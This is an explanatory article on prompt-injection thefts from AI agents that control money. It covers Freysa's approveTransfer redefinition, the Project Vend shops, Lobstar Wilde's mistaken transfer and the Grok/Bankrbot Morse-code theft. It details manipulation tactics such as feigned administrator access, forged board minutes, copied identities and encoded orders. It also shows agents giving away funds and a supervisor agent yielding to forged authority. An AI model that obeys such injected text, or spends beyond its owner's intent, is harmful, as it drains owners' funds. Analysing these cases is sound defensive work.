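# Prompt injection thefts from AI agents that hold money, 2024 to 2026

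## How an AI agent comes to control money, and what prompt injection is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request such as "transfer this amount to this address", which other software executes. If the tools include a cryptocurrency wallet, a payment card or a trading account, the agent can spend money. People and companies have been building such agents since late 2024.

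Prompt injection is text that an AI agent treats as an instruction even though it comes from someone without authority over the agent. It may only make an ordinary chatbot give a foolish answer, but it may make an agent with a wallet send money to whoever wrote the text. In May 2026, for instance, a post on X led two AI systems, Grok and Bankrbot, to send away tokens worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000, according to *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents.

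### Wallets, keys and tokens

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep synchronized, and a token is a unit of value on that ledger. Some tokens, such as the stablecoin USDC, stay close to one dollar, while others can change price sharply within an hour. In AI, "token" also means a small piece of text that a model processes. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, warns against confusing the two, because one agent can use both at once, with text tokens for reasoning and crypto tokens for payment.

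Crypto tokens belong to an address on the ledger, and whoever holds that address's private key, a long secret number, can spend them. To make a transfer, the holder's software uses the key to compute a digital signature over the transfer's details. The network's computers can verify the signature without seeing the key, but they do not check who asked for the transfer or why. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, defines a wallet as software or hardware that stores private keys, derives addresses, presents balances and signs transactions for its user. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, describes signing power as a "bearer asset". Like cash, it works for anyone who has it, whereas the access key to an ordinary web service usually carries limited permissions that the service can revoke.

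With a custodial wallet, a company such as an exchange holds the key and pays on the customer's instructions, as a bank would. With self-custody, the user holds the key. Wallets for agents can use other arrangements. *Agentic wallet contracts*, part of the TON blockchain's documentation, describes a design in which the agent creates and keeps its own signing key while the user remains the wallet's owner. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) explains that the crypto company Coinbase keeps the key in a sealed area of its servers, and that the key never enters the text the model reads. MetaMask's *Architecture* describes a wallet that supports a similar server-held key or one that the user supplies.

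Storing the key where the model can't read it prevents anyone from tricking the model into revealing it. This protects much less against prompt injection, because the agent can still request a payment, and the server will sign any request that passes its rules.

### How agents came to hold funds

Social media bots were among the first agents with wallets to attract attention, in late 2024. Toolkits soon made such agents easy to build. Coinbase released one toolkit, AgentKit, more than a year before it launched Agentic Wallets in February 2026. Agentic Wallets comes with ready-made functions for sending, trading and earning. Reppel and Nickerson give the example of a trading agent that finds a better return at three in the morning and moves the funds without asking for approval, because its owner set the permissions beforehand.

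Shopping agents arrived through the existing payment industry. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an International Monetary Fund note, lists OpenAI's checkout inside ChatGPT, Amazon's "Buy for Me", Google's checkout standard for AI search, and schemes from Visa and Mastercard to register agents and tell them apart from malicious bots. According to the note, a person typically still reviews and completes the purchase.

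Adoption is hard to measure, and the headline numbers are misleading. Most of them concern x402, a protocol that builds payment into a web request. A server answers a request with a price, and the buyer's software resends the request with a signed payment attached. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated. The running total rose from about 1,500 by the middle of 2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, and over 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents.

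Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined almost the same set of payments, counting 136.7 million on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. About 21% of the payments were fictitious, with an address paying itself or money moving in a closed loop, and another 64% stayed within clusters of linked wallets. Inflating the count costs almost nothing because an intermediary pays the network fees. Ling and colleagues could trace only about $188,000 to an identifiable service, and estimated that independent payments totaled at most $20.3 million. Other adjusted figures are also low. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, for example, gives about $15.0 million since May 2025.

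Even real purchases need not come from agents, because an ordinary script can also use x402. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, a study by the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) started with $52.7 million in payments across three blockchains and removed those that did not look like commerce. Hodge judged that between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million came from agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million in well over a year, but concedes that the method may miss agents that repeatedly pay a single service. The low estimate is about the amount stolen from the Grok-linked wallet in a single theft. These studies count purchases and leave out the balances that bots and trading agents hold, which a thief would try to steal.

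### One payment, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to pay a supplier's emailed invoice for 200 USDC. Davidovic and Tourpe divide such a payment into three layers: intent, authorisation and settlement. A language model works in the intent layer, where the same prompt can produce different outputs. As a design principle, they say fixed rules should govern the other two layers, but many real agents depart from this. In more detail, the payment goes through six steps, and an outsider can interfere at each.

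1. The owner types the request. If the agent also takes messages from the public, as a social media bot does, a stranger can type one too. So can someone who has stolen the owner's password.

2. The agent's software assembles the text that the model will read. It includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the owner's request, descriptions of the available tools, perhaps notes stored from earlier sessions, and the email with its invoice. Outsiders wrote some of this. Anyone who can place words in an email, a web page or the agent's stored notes can reach the model without ever talking to it.

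3. The model produces a tool call that names a recipient and an amount. Base's *CDP Agentic Wallet* gives a picture of the tools on offer: an agent can add funds, send USDC to an address, swap tokens and search for paid services. If an outsider's text has had its effect, the result shows up here, as a correctly formed request with the wrong recipient. An attacker who has altered the tool's code can also change the recipient after the model has chosen the right one.

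4. A policy check follows, if the designer built one. MetaMask's service may simulate the transaction, scan it for known threats and compare it with the owner's limits. When the scan flags a payment or a rule requires approval, the service holds it until the owner agrees by phone or email. Coinbase lets owners cap the amount per transaction and per session. An outsider can try to deceive the person who approves, and a cap does not stop a theft that fits under it. With x402, Hodge notes, no human review takes place between the agent's signature and the payment.

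5. The wallet signs. A thief who already has the private key can start here and ignore the agent altogether.

6. The signed transfer goes out to the network and settles. In x402 an intermediary, the facilitator, broadcasts it and pays the fee. Outsiders have less scope at this stage, but some remains. Pending transactions are often public, and Algithami describes how traders place their own orders around someone else's to profit from the change in price. That matters for an agent that trades, and hardly at all for one that pays an invoice.

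### Why the money seldom comes back

NIST's *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) says that when a blockchain network is operating normally, nobody can change a transaction after it is published. *What To Know About Cryptocurrency*, a guide from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, says that someone who has paid in cryptocurrency can usually recover the money only if the recipient sends it back. Exchanges and the issuers of some tokens can freeze stolen funds within their control, so recovery is sometimes possible, but victims have no general right to it.

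Card and bank payments also become final at settlement, but an identifiable institution is responsible for them, and the law can require it to reimburse the customer with a second payment. According to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, a US consumer who gives the bank adequate notice is usually liable for $50 of unauthorised credit card transactions and up to $500 of unauthorised electronic transfers. The large card networks voluntarily charge cardholders nothing for unauthorised payments.

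These protections apply only to unauthorised payments, and it is harder to say whether a payment was unauthorised when an agent made it. Under Regulation E, the US rule for electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a consumer who gives an agent the credentials to pay is presumed to have authorised what it does with them. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), another law firm's note, explains that the presumption holds even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. A bank could plausibly argue that it covers a payment an agent made because of a prompt injection, though the customer could at least dispute this with the bank.

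### Why a model can take a stranger's text for an order

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form, for example in the surname field, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the user's input, so that the database never interprets the input as a command.

A language model has no equivalent separation. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the model receives one run of text and predicts the next token. The system prompt, the owner's request and the supplier's email are all part of that text, in the same form. Developers can label passages as data, or train a model to give some instructions priority over others. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C describes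 them as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and thinks a complete fix may never come.

An attacker can get text in front of the model in two ways. In a direct injection, the attacker types it to the agent in conversation. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts it in material the agent will read while working, such as a web page, an email or a stored memory. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate. Direct injection requires an agent that accepts messages from strangers, but indirect injection can also reach an agent that talks only to its owner, if it reads things other people wrote.

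In computer security, a program in this position has been called a "confused deputy" since 1988, when Hardy told a "nearly true story" about the computing company Tymshare in *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler there, a program that translates other programs into runnable form, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing records.

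Each part of that system worked as intended. Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not keep them separate. He proposed tying the right to use a file to the act of naming it. A user who wanted output in a certain file would have to pass the compiler the right to write there, and the compiler would use only that right.

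An agent with a wallet has the same problem. It has its owner's authority to spend, and a stranger's text can name the recipient. Engineers could rebuild the compiler to keep its two authorities separate, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should limit what a confused one can do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be a poor choice for it.

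### Telling prompt injection from other thefts

The press uses "AI agent hack" to describe many different events. A theft counts as a prompt injection theft only if a model could move money, an outsider's text changed what the model did, and value moved as a result. This definition excludes chatbots that only gave someone bad advice, because they could not move money, and laboratory demonstrations and failed attempts, because no value moved.

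The blockchain doesn't record whether an outsider's text changed the agent's behaviour, so this is the hard part to show. Hodge points out that a script and an agent leave identical traces there. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, can enforce a spending limit, but Gong notes that it cannot by itself determine whether a malicious web page manipulated the agent that requested the payment. The evidence has to come from what the model read, as preserved in public posts, saved conversations or the operator's logs. If only the operator has the logs, everyone else has to rely on the operator's account.

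Thefts and losses that fail the test fall into four categories.

| Category | What happened | Why it fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen access | An attacker obtained a key, password or login session and used it to order or sign a payment | The attacker used the owner's authority, or bypassed the model |
| Tampered components | An attacker altered code that the agent or wallet runs, such as a plug-in or software library | The altered code redirected the money, whatever text the model read |
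| Deceived human | An attacker persuaded a person to approve a payment, reveal a secret or install something | The person's decision led to the loss |
| An agent's own error | The agent misread its task, or got an amount or address wrong | No outsider's text caused the payment |

Some cases are borderline. An attacker who steals the password to an agent's control panel and types a payment order there is using text, but the case counts as stolen access because the order arrives through the channel reserved for the owner. A plug-in counts as an indirect injection if its written description contains a hidden order for the model, and as a tampered component if its code secretly replaces the recipient's address.

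## Talking an agent into paying

Anyone who can send an agent a message can try to talk it into paying. The best-documented attempts were a paid contest, trials in which office staff and journalists had permission to cheat a shopkeeping agent, and the largest transfer, which the operator described as a blunder. None was a theft, but they are worth studying because a record of what people typed usually survives, which leaves less doubt about why the agent paid.

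### The Freysa contest

On 22 November 2024 a chatbot called Freysa went online with a prize fund in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and a player who got it to release the fund could keep the money. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, according to Card's sceptical essay about the contest. Its system prompt told it never to send the money and said that doing so would count as failure "regardless of anything that is said", as quoted in The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024). The developers had published the prompt and the program's source code, as Willison points out in *0xfreysa/agent*, so players could study both before paying.

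The first message cost $10, and the price rose 0.78% with each message, doubling about every 90 messages, up to a ceiling of $4,500. Seventy percent of each fee went into the prize fund, which began at $3,000 according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the published code. If 1,500 attempts produced no winner, a timer would start. The games generally gave the largest share to the last person to write before time ran out and split the rest among the other players.

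In about a week, 195 people sent 482 messages. Some posed as security auditors. Others made philosophical or emotional appeals, and one argued that releasing the money would build trust between humans and machines. Message 482, from a user called p0pular.eth, won the fund, which held 13.19 ether according to Alea Research. The Block valued the fund at $47,316 and the last fee at $449.22, while Willison reports about $45,000 and $444.36. Players paid in ether, so the dollar figures probably differ because of the exchange rate. Under the fee formula, the 482 messages cost players more than $50,000 in total.

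According to The Decoder, the player began the winning message by pretending to have administrator access, which implied a right to override earlier instructions, and stopped the model from adding its usual warnings. The player then described approveTransfer, the model's function for paying out the prize, as the way to accept incoming money. Finally, the player announced a $100 contribution, and the model called the function to approve it.

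The failed attempts that The Block describes all pressed the model to make an exception to its rule, but the winning message did not. A model can follow "never send the money" and still call the function that sends it, if it treats that function as a way to receive money. The function's name made this mistake easier, since one can approve either an incoming or an outgoing transfer. Once the model called the function, the surrounding program ran its code regardless of how the model had interpreted the name.

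Some coverage missed the redefinition, which explains why the model could treat a payout as harmless. PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI’s Achilles’ Heel, Experts Say* quotes a marketer at the security company Huntress who attributed the win to asking the model to ignore all previous instructions. That explains the pretended administrator access at most.

Two more rounds followed within weeks, and The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports that players won both. Act II kept the same challenge but capped the fee at $20, because the cost of Act I had scared people off. Someone won $12,920 in a similar way. In Act III, the developers hid the system prompt at first and revealed it over seven days. They also changed the goal, giving each player five messages to get the bot to say "I love you". The fee cap was $200, 80% of the fees went into the fund,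 and the winner took $20,843.

The three prizes came to about $81,000. None of the changes The Block describes put a check between the model's decision and the payment. The next two games involved no guarding. Players were to submit entries for a guide to memes and an encyclopedia, and the bot would score the entries by criteria it would reveal later.

### What a game can show about theft

Freysa was a successful direct injection but not a theft, so its prizes don't belong in any total of stolen money. The rules promised the prize money to whoever could get it out, and most of it came from the other players, who had agreed to those rules. Card compares the arrangement to poker with a cut for the house. However, the OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, lists the first win as an "unauthorized transfer" that harmed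 property.

The game is some of the best real-world evidence that text can make a model pay, because the prompt, code and conversation are public and the payment followed directly from the message. An emphatic rule in the system prompt did not stop this 2024 model from giving away all the money it held.

The game provides very little evidence of how often such attacks succeed. Players sent different messages, so one win in 482 does not mean that an attack succeeds 0.2% of the time. The winning message might have worked every time, or once in fifty tries. Card could not tell whether the developers had set the model to answer with some randomness. If they had, even a poor message had a small chance of winning, and the winner may have been partly lucky. A similar approach won Act II, which is evidence against pure luck.

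The conditions also differed from those of a theft, in both directions. Players had the code and the prompt, so they could rehearse on a copy of their own, and a growing prize gave skilled people a reason to try. A thief may have to work without seeing the prompt. On the other hand, by the end of the game every attempt cost more than $400, whereas a bot that answers the public on social media usually charges nothing, and a thief can go on trying until something works or somebody notices. (Another contest, APort Vault, bears on limits enforced outside the model and comes up there.)

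### Lobstar Wilde: a small request and a very large transfer

In February 2026, an agent named Lobstar Wilde transferred far more money than a stranger had asked it for. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given the agent $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn this into $1 million without making mistakes. It could trade, search the web, post on X, and read and write its own files. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that Pash cared less about guardrails than about giving the agent desires and a personality, and advised other developers against telling agents what not to do.

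Strangers soon created a token named after the bot, LOBSTAR, and assigned 5% of the supply to its wallet. The agent began giving small amounts of the token to people who asked for help, usually with an insult. Then an X user calling himself "treasure David" wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment, and included a wallet address. The agent sent him all its LOBSTAR, 52,439,283 tokens according to ChainCatcher. At the market price they came to about $441,000, which may not have been their real value.

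Pash later published an explanation, which SolanaFloor summarises. The agent's session had crashed because a tool's name exceeded a character limit, and the crash prevented the software from saving the agent's recent memory. When Pash started a new session, the agent still had its identity files and long-term notes, but it had lost the conversation that recorded how many tokens it held and where they had come from. It reconstructed the habit of buying some LOBSTAR and giving it away from its notes. It bought a small amount, checked the balance, saw 52 million tokens, mistook all of them for the new purchase and sent them.

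ChainCatcher also reports a rival theory from people who followed the case on X, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth 4 SOL, but sent a thousand times that amount. This fits the numbers less well. The amount sent was the agent's whole holding, which would be a coincidence if the cause were an error of three decimal places. Also, at the price implied by the $441,000 valuation, 4 SOL would have bought about 38,000 tokens, though this is weaker evidence because the token's price was moving.

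Both theories treat the transfer as an error, as do most published accounts. ChainCatcher reports that Pash explicitly denied that there was a prompt injection. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) calls the transfer accidental, and *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) lists it among agent failures as a reported error.

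The public post supports that reading, because the stranger asked for 4 SOL and gave no reason to send more. The agent already gave small sums to people who asked, and Pash had left it free to do so. It paid this person at that moment because he asked, but the amount was a result of its lost memory. The payment is therefore better described as an error prompted by a request than as a prompt injection theft. If the stranger made up the uncle, he did deceive the agent, but only into making the intended gift of about $320.

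Some doubt remains because the blockchain can't confirm Pash's account of the crash. Traders speculated that the transfer was a publicity stunt, and attention did raise the token's price afterwards. The agent posted that it had tried to send a beggar four dollars, but this matches neither the request nor the size of its usual gifts.

### Shops run by an agent

The shop experiments gave large groups of people weeks to try to persuade a single agent. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let one of Anthropic's Claude models run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. It had instructions to make a profit.

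Employees talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and others then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. The cubes had become a craze after one employee's joke, and Claudius sold many of them at a loss. When someone questioned a 25% employee discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were employees, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Mismanages Store, Causes Financial Loss and Chaos* (2025) puts the loss at over $200. Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

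Most of this was haggling. Customers are entitled to ask for a lower price, and an agent that agrees too readily has bargained badly but has not mistaken the customer for its boss. Some incidents at other sites went further. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users, who typically made several attempts a day at each site to fool the agent. Someone at one of these sites created a Slack profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee. The software showed the agent only people's names, so the agent could not tell the two apart and agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order was placed, because a human still had to complete every purchase.

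In the most lopsided deal of any of these trials, described in the same report, an agent offered $50 of store credit for $1 during a "happy hour". One customer asked for a thousand of these, then persuaded the agent to accept some of the new credit as payment for them. Andon Labs counts this as a direct loss of $49,000. The agent also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After a customer questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the happy hour orders, so most of the losses were never realized.

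### Adding a supervisor

For a second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and let Claudius see what it had paid for each item. They also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, which set targets for Claudius and had to approve its financial decisions. According to Anthropic's report on this phase, *Project Vend* (2025), discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each one gave up all the revenue from the sale.

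The shop became profitable in most weeks. Anthropic suspects this happened despite the supervisor, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Anthropic gives more credit to a procedure that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Customers had also grown tired of asking for deals, which may explain part of the improvement.

One employee also claimed, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted for a certain name for the new chief executive. Claudius accepted the claim but mistook the vote on a name for a vote on who should have the job, and announced that a staff member called Mihir had won. The people running the experiment had to give the job back to Cash.

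Late in 2025 Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try both versions. Joanna Stern's account, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, describes three weeks with a cabinet and a fridge that had no locks or sensors. The first version, on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed its rules while only a few people were in the chat. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it declared a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, made up a company rule and told Claudius that it was breaking the rule and had to stop charging, so it set every price to zero.

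Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and added another agent, Seymour Cash. Cash stopped the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected price cuts and special requests. Long then produced a PDF that purported to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation with a mission to bring fun to the newsroom, along with minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Cash, and after they discussed it, Cash gave in and everything was free again.

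Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because a long history had filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic added that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones its customers use. Both points are reasons not to generalize from the newsroom's results to Claude models as a whole.

A newer Andon Labs agent, Vendo, resisted manipulation better in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trick it before a conference. One forged a letter on hotel stationery that named senior Fortune staff and instructed Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected it. But the journalists had been asking for items such as firearms and marijuana, and even the first Claudius refused orders of that kind. If the letter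 was meant to support one of those requests, we can learn little from its failure about whether a forged letter could still get a discount.

Customers could still talk agents into small favours that a human shopkeeper might also have granted. In April 2026 a customer at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna, asked for a discount because he might make a YouTube video about his visit. He left with a free sweatshirt, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

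### The recurring moves

The same few tactics recur across these cases, and each relies on a claim the agent could not verify with the information it had.

| Move | Example | What the agent could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Redefining a function | Freysa's transfer function, presented as a way to receive money | What the code behind the function's name would do |
| Claiming authority | The invented newspaper rule; the copied Slack profile | Whether the rule existed; who was really writing |
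| Forging evidence | The false company papers and board minutes | Whether the company had that status and the board had met |
| Appealing to sympathy | The uncle with tetanus | Whether he was ill, or existed at all |
| Promising a benefit | The YouTube video | Whether the customer would make it |

In some of these cases, developers could easily have supplied the missing fact. Freysa's developers knew which way the money would move, and their program could have checked the transfer against the model's stated purpose before paying. Andon Labs could have given its agent a unique identifier for each Slack account, and says better foresight would easily have prevented the MacBook incident.

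Forged documents are harder to deal with. Claudius could have asked the supposed board members named in the minutes, who were in the same Slack channel, but some of them might have confirmed the story for fun. It needed a source that the customers could not influence, such as Andon Labs. Seymour Cash was not an independent check, because it heard about the board's supposed decision from Claudius and had no better access to the facts.

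Nobody could have verified the uncle's illness in the time it takes to answer a post on X. That may not matter much for a gift of $320, if the owner is happy for the agent to be generous. But software can check the amount without knowing anything about the uncle. Hua and colleagues point out that checking whether a payment exceeds a cap doesn't require establishing anyone's intent.

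## The Grok and Bankrbot theft: one agent's words taken as another's orders

On 4 May 2026, an attacker took 3 billion DRB tokens by getting Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X, to publicly post a sentence. Bankrbot, another company's bot, carried out the sentence as an order to spend from Grok's wallet. The attacker did not have to persuade Bankrbot, whereas customers in the shop trials had to persuade the agent that held the goods.

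### How a chatbot came to have a wallet

Bankrbot makes crypto transactions for people who post requests to it in plain language. The bot automatically creates a wallet on the Base blockchain for each X account that first interacts with it, according to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025). A login service called Privy ties the wallet to the X account.

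On 7 March 2025 a user asked Grok to suggest a name for a new token. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot (DRB), and Bankrbot created the token on behalf of Grok's account. At the time, an account needed 5 million of Bankr's own tokens to launch anything. Grok's new wallet held too few, so someone from the Bankrbot community sent the rest. xAI did not arrange or permit this, according to *Grok AI unofficial crypto wallet hacked with an NFT* (Gerard, 2026), an episode of the podcast Pivot to AI.

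Users soon had Grok launch 16 more tokens. *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) reports that DRB's total market value reached $38 million within three days. Part of the fee on every trade went to the wallet of the token's creator, Grok. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* put the fees above $500,000 within about a week. *Grok's Million Dollar Moment is Loading*, a newsletter by mleejr from that spring, says that the fees arrived partly in ether and partly in DRB, and that the wallet by then held about 1.2% of all DRB. Gerard says instead that the people behind DRB stocked the wallet for publicity, but the fees are enough to explain a large holding.

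Later on 7 March, the wallet's first day, a user manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ether of the fees, Peaster writes. In response, Bankr made its bot ignore Grok altogether. Bankr's anonymous founder, who goes by Deployer, told The Block that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet".

By the definition used here, this was already a small prompt injection theft, fourteen months before the May 2026 case that made the news. Few people seem to have noticed it. Crowdfund Insider's *DeFi and Crypto Ecosystem Faces Considerable Threats from Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* (2026), which summarises a report by MetaMask, calls the May 2026 theft the first documented case of a prompt injection draining a live wallet. The OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions*, an AI-generated entry on the token launches, classes them as a hazard that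 had not yet harmed anyone, and wrongly places Grok's wallet on the Solana blockchain. The evidence for the earlier theft is thin, consisting of Peaster's article and the post by Grok that it links to.

Grok answers members of the public who tag it on X, so anyone who could get it to write a particular sentence could spend the money in its wallet without breaking into its account. In the newsletter, mleejr pointed out that the login to that account was the wallet's only protection, and reasonably asked whether xAI would keep the account secure.

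### The theft of 4 May 2026

By 2026 Bankr had a membership scheme called Bankr Club. Wallets that held its membership NFT, a one-of-a-kind token on the blockchain, could do more through Bankrbot. Before the theft, one of these NFTs arrived in Grok's wallet and gave it wider rights to transfer and swap tokens.

The attacker then posted a message asking Grok to turn a disguised text into plain words. Grok posted the plain text in a public reply, which tagged Bankrbot and contained a request to send 3 billion DRB to the attacker's address. Bankrbot, which monitors X for such requests, signed the transfer and sent it to the network without human review, then announced it on X.

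The tokens then went to a second wallet, and the attacker quickly sold them. His X account disappeared within minutes of the transfer, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. DRB's price crashed and then recovered. Most of the money later came back to Grok's wallet in ether and USDC instead of DRB.

Bankr's team said afterwards that it has neither the keys to the wallet nor custody of it, and that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet. That may be right about ownership, but Bankr's software could trigger a signed transfer from the wallet without approval from anyone at xAI, which was all the attacker needed.

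### What rests on the ledger and what rests on posts

Anyone can verify part of this story on the blockchain. John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* gives the transaction's identifier and block number, which readers can use to look up the amount, the two addresses and the time. The blockchain also records where the tokens went next and what came back.

Every explanation of why Bankrbot paid relies on posts: Bankrbot's announcement, Bankr's statements, other users' accounts of what they saw, and Grok's later comments, which called the event a prompt injection attack. The attacker deleted his message. CryptoSlate could not examine it for *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, and John writes that nobody has recovered the exact text.

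MEXC's *X user tricks Grok and Bankrbot into sending $200K using Morse code* (2026) prints a version of the decoded message. The wording comes from Grok's replies to later questions, which included a caveat that the original might have differed slightly. A chatbot's account of a deleted post is poor evidence for exact words, because the model may have assembled it from other people's posts about the theft. The gist is more reliable, since the token and the amount in Grok's version match the transfer on the ledger.

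Whether the Morse code worked is uncertain. Most accounts say it did, but Gerard describes two requests, one to translate Morse code and another to assemble a string of text, and says the second succeeded. Crowdfund Insider mentions commands hidden in a coding query but no Morse code. CryptoSlate reports Morse code, possibly mixed with programming tricks. The simplest explanation is that the attacker tried both and the press focused on the more colourful one. Either way, Grok turned disguised text into a readable order.

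Reports also disagree about who sent the membership token to Grok's wallet. BeInCrypto, John, MEXC and AMBCrypto say the attacker did, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says the attacker "reportedly" did. Gerard says a different X user sent it on 3 May and publicly welcomed Grok to the club, and that the attacker appeared only the next day. CryptoSlate says the attacker found the token already in the wallet, which fits Gerard's version better.

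The ledger would show which address sent the token and when, but John cites a transaction only for the theft. Even that record might not identify the giver, because one person can own several addresses and X accounts. If Gerard is right, the attacker may have been an opportunist who noticed that a stranger's gift had made the wallet usable.

The amounts of money vary as well.

| Account | Value of the tokens taken | Share returned |
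|---|---|---|
| BeInCrypto | About $150,000 in the headline, near $174,000 in the text | About 80% |
| John | About $174,000 | Most |
| AMBCrypto | $155,000 to $180,000 | 80% to 88%, not fully verified |
| CryptoSlate | $155,000 to $200,000 | 80% |
| MEXC | About $200,000 | All |
| Crowdfund Insider | About $204,000 | Returned, with no share given |

Nobody disputes the number of tokens, which was 3 billion. With that many, a difference of less than two thousandths of a cent in the price per DRB changes the total from $150,000 to $204,000. The price was also falling as the attacker sold, in a market that MEXC describes as extremely thinly traded, so any dollar figure depends heavily on which minute's price is used.

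For the share returned, 80% is the best-supported figure. It comes from Deployer, and the DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community that rejects much of Bankr's account, uses the same number. MEXC's article appeared on the day of the theft, before the dispute about the remainder had become public, and may have taken a large repayment for a complete one. (What the missing fifth does to the net loss is a matter for the section on losses.)

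Accounts differ on what to call the remaining 20%. CryptoSlate says it was reportedly an informal bug bounty (a reward for finding a flaw), and Crowdfund Insider suggests the attacker may have wanted to show that the attack was feasible. The DRB Task Force calls the whole incident theft and says he offered to return 80% only after community members had obtained his personal details. The Task Force has the better case, because someone who wanted to demonstrate a flaw could have moved a few tokens and reported it, and would have had no reason to sell 3 billion of them and delete his account.

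### How Bankr lost its own safeguard

The block that Bankr introduced in March 2025 was crude, but it was the right kind of protection because it was an external limit, a rule that ordinary software enforces regardless of a model's output. Bankrbot ignored all posts from Grok's account, so an attacker could not get around the block with better wording.

Deployer said after the theft that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had the block hard-coded, to prevent one language model from passing an injection to another, and that the developers did not carry it over when they rewrote the agent. *Indirect prompt injection*, an analysis by the security firm Zealynx, says instead that the team deliberately removed the block before launch. But the only evidence it offers is Deployer's public admission, and CryptoSlate and BeInCrypto both report that Deployer described an omission during the rewrite.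 Although Deployer has an obvious interest in the milder version, there is no good reason to prefer Zealynx's.

An omission is also plausible, because users complain when a rewrite loses a feature they liked, but hardly anyone would notice that a bot could answer Grok again. The developers could have caught the omission with an automated test that sent the new agent a command from Grok's account and checked that the agent did nothing.

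In March 2025 Deployer recommended using the fees to buy DRB and destroy it, which would have reduced the sum at risk. But the wallet had no administrator at xAI to act on the advice, and it still held at least 3 billion DRB when the block disappeared.

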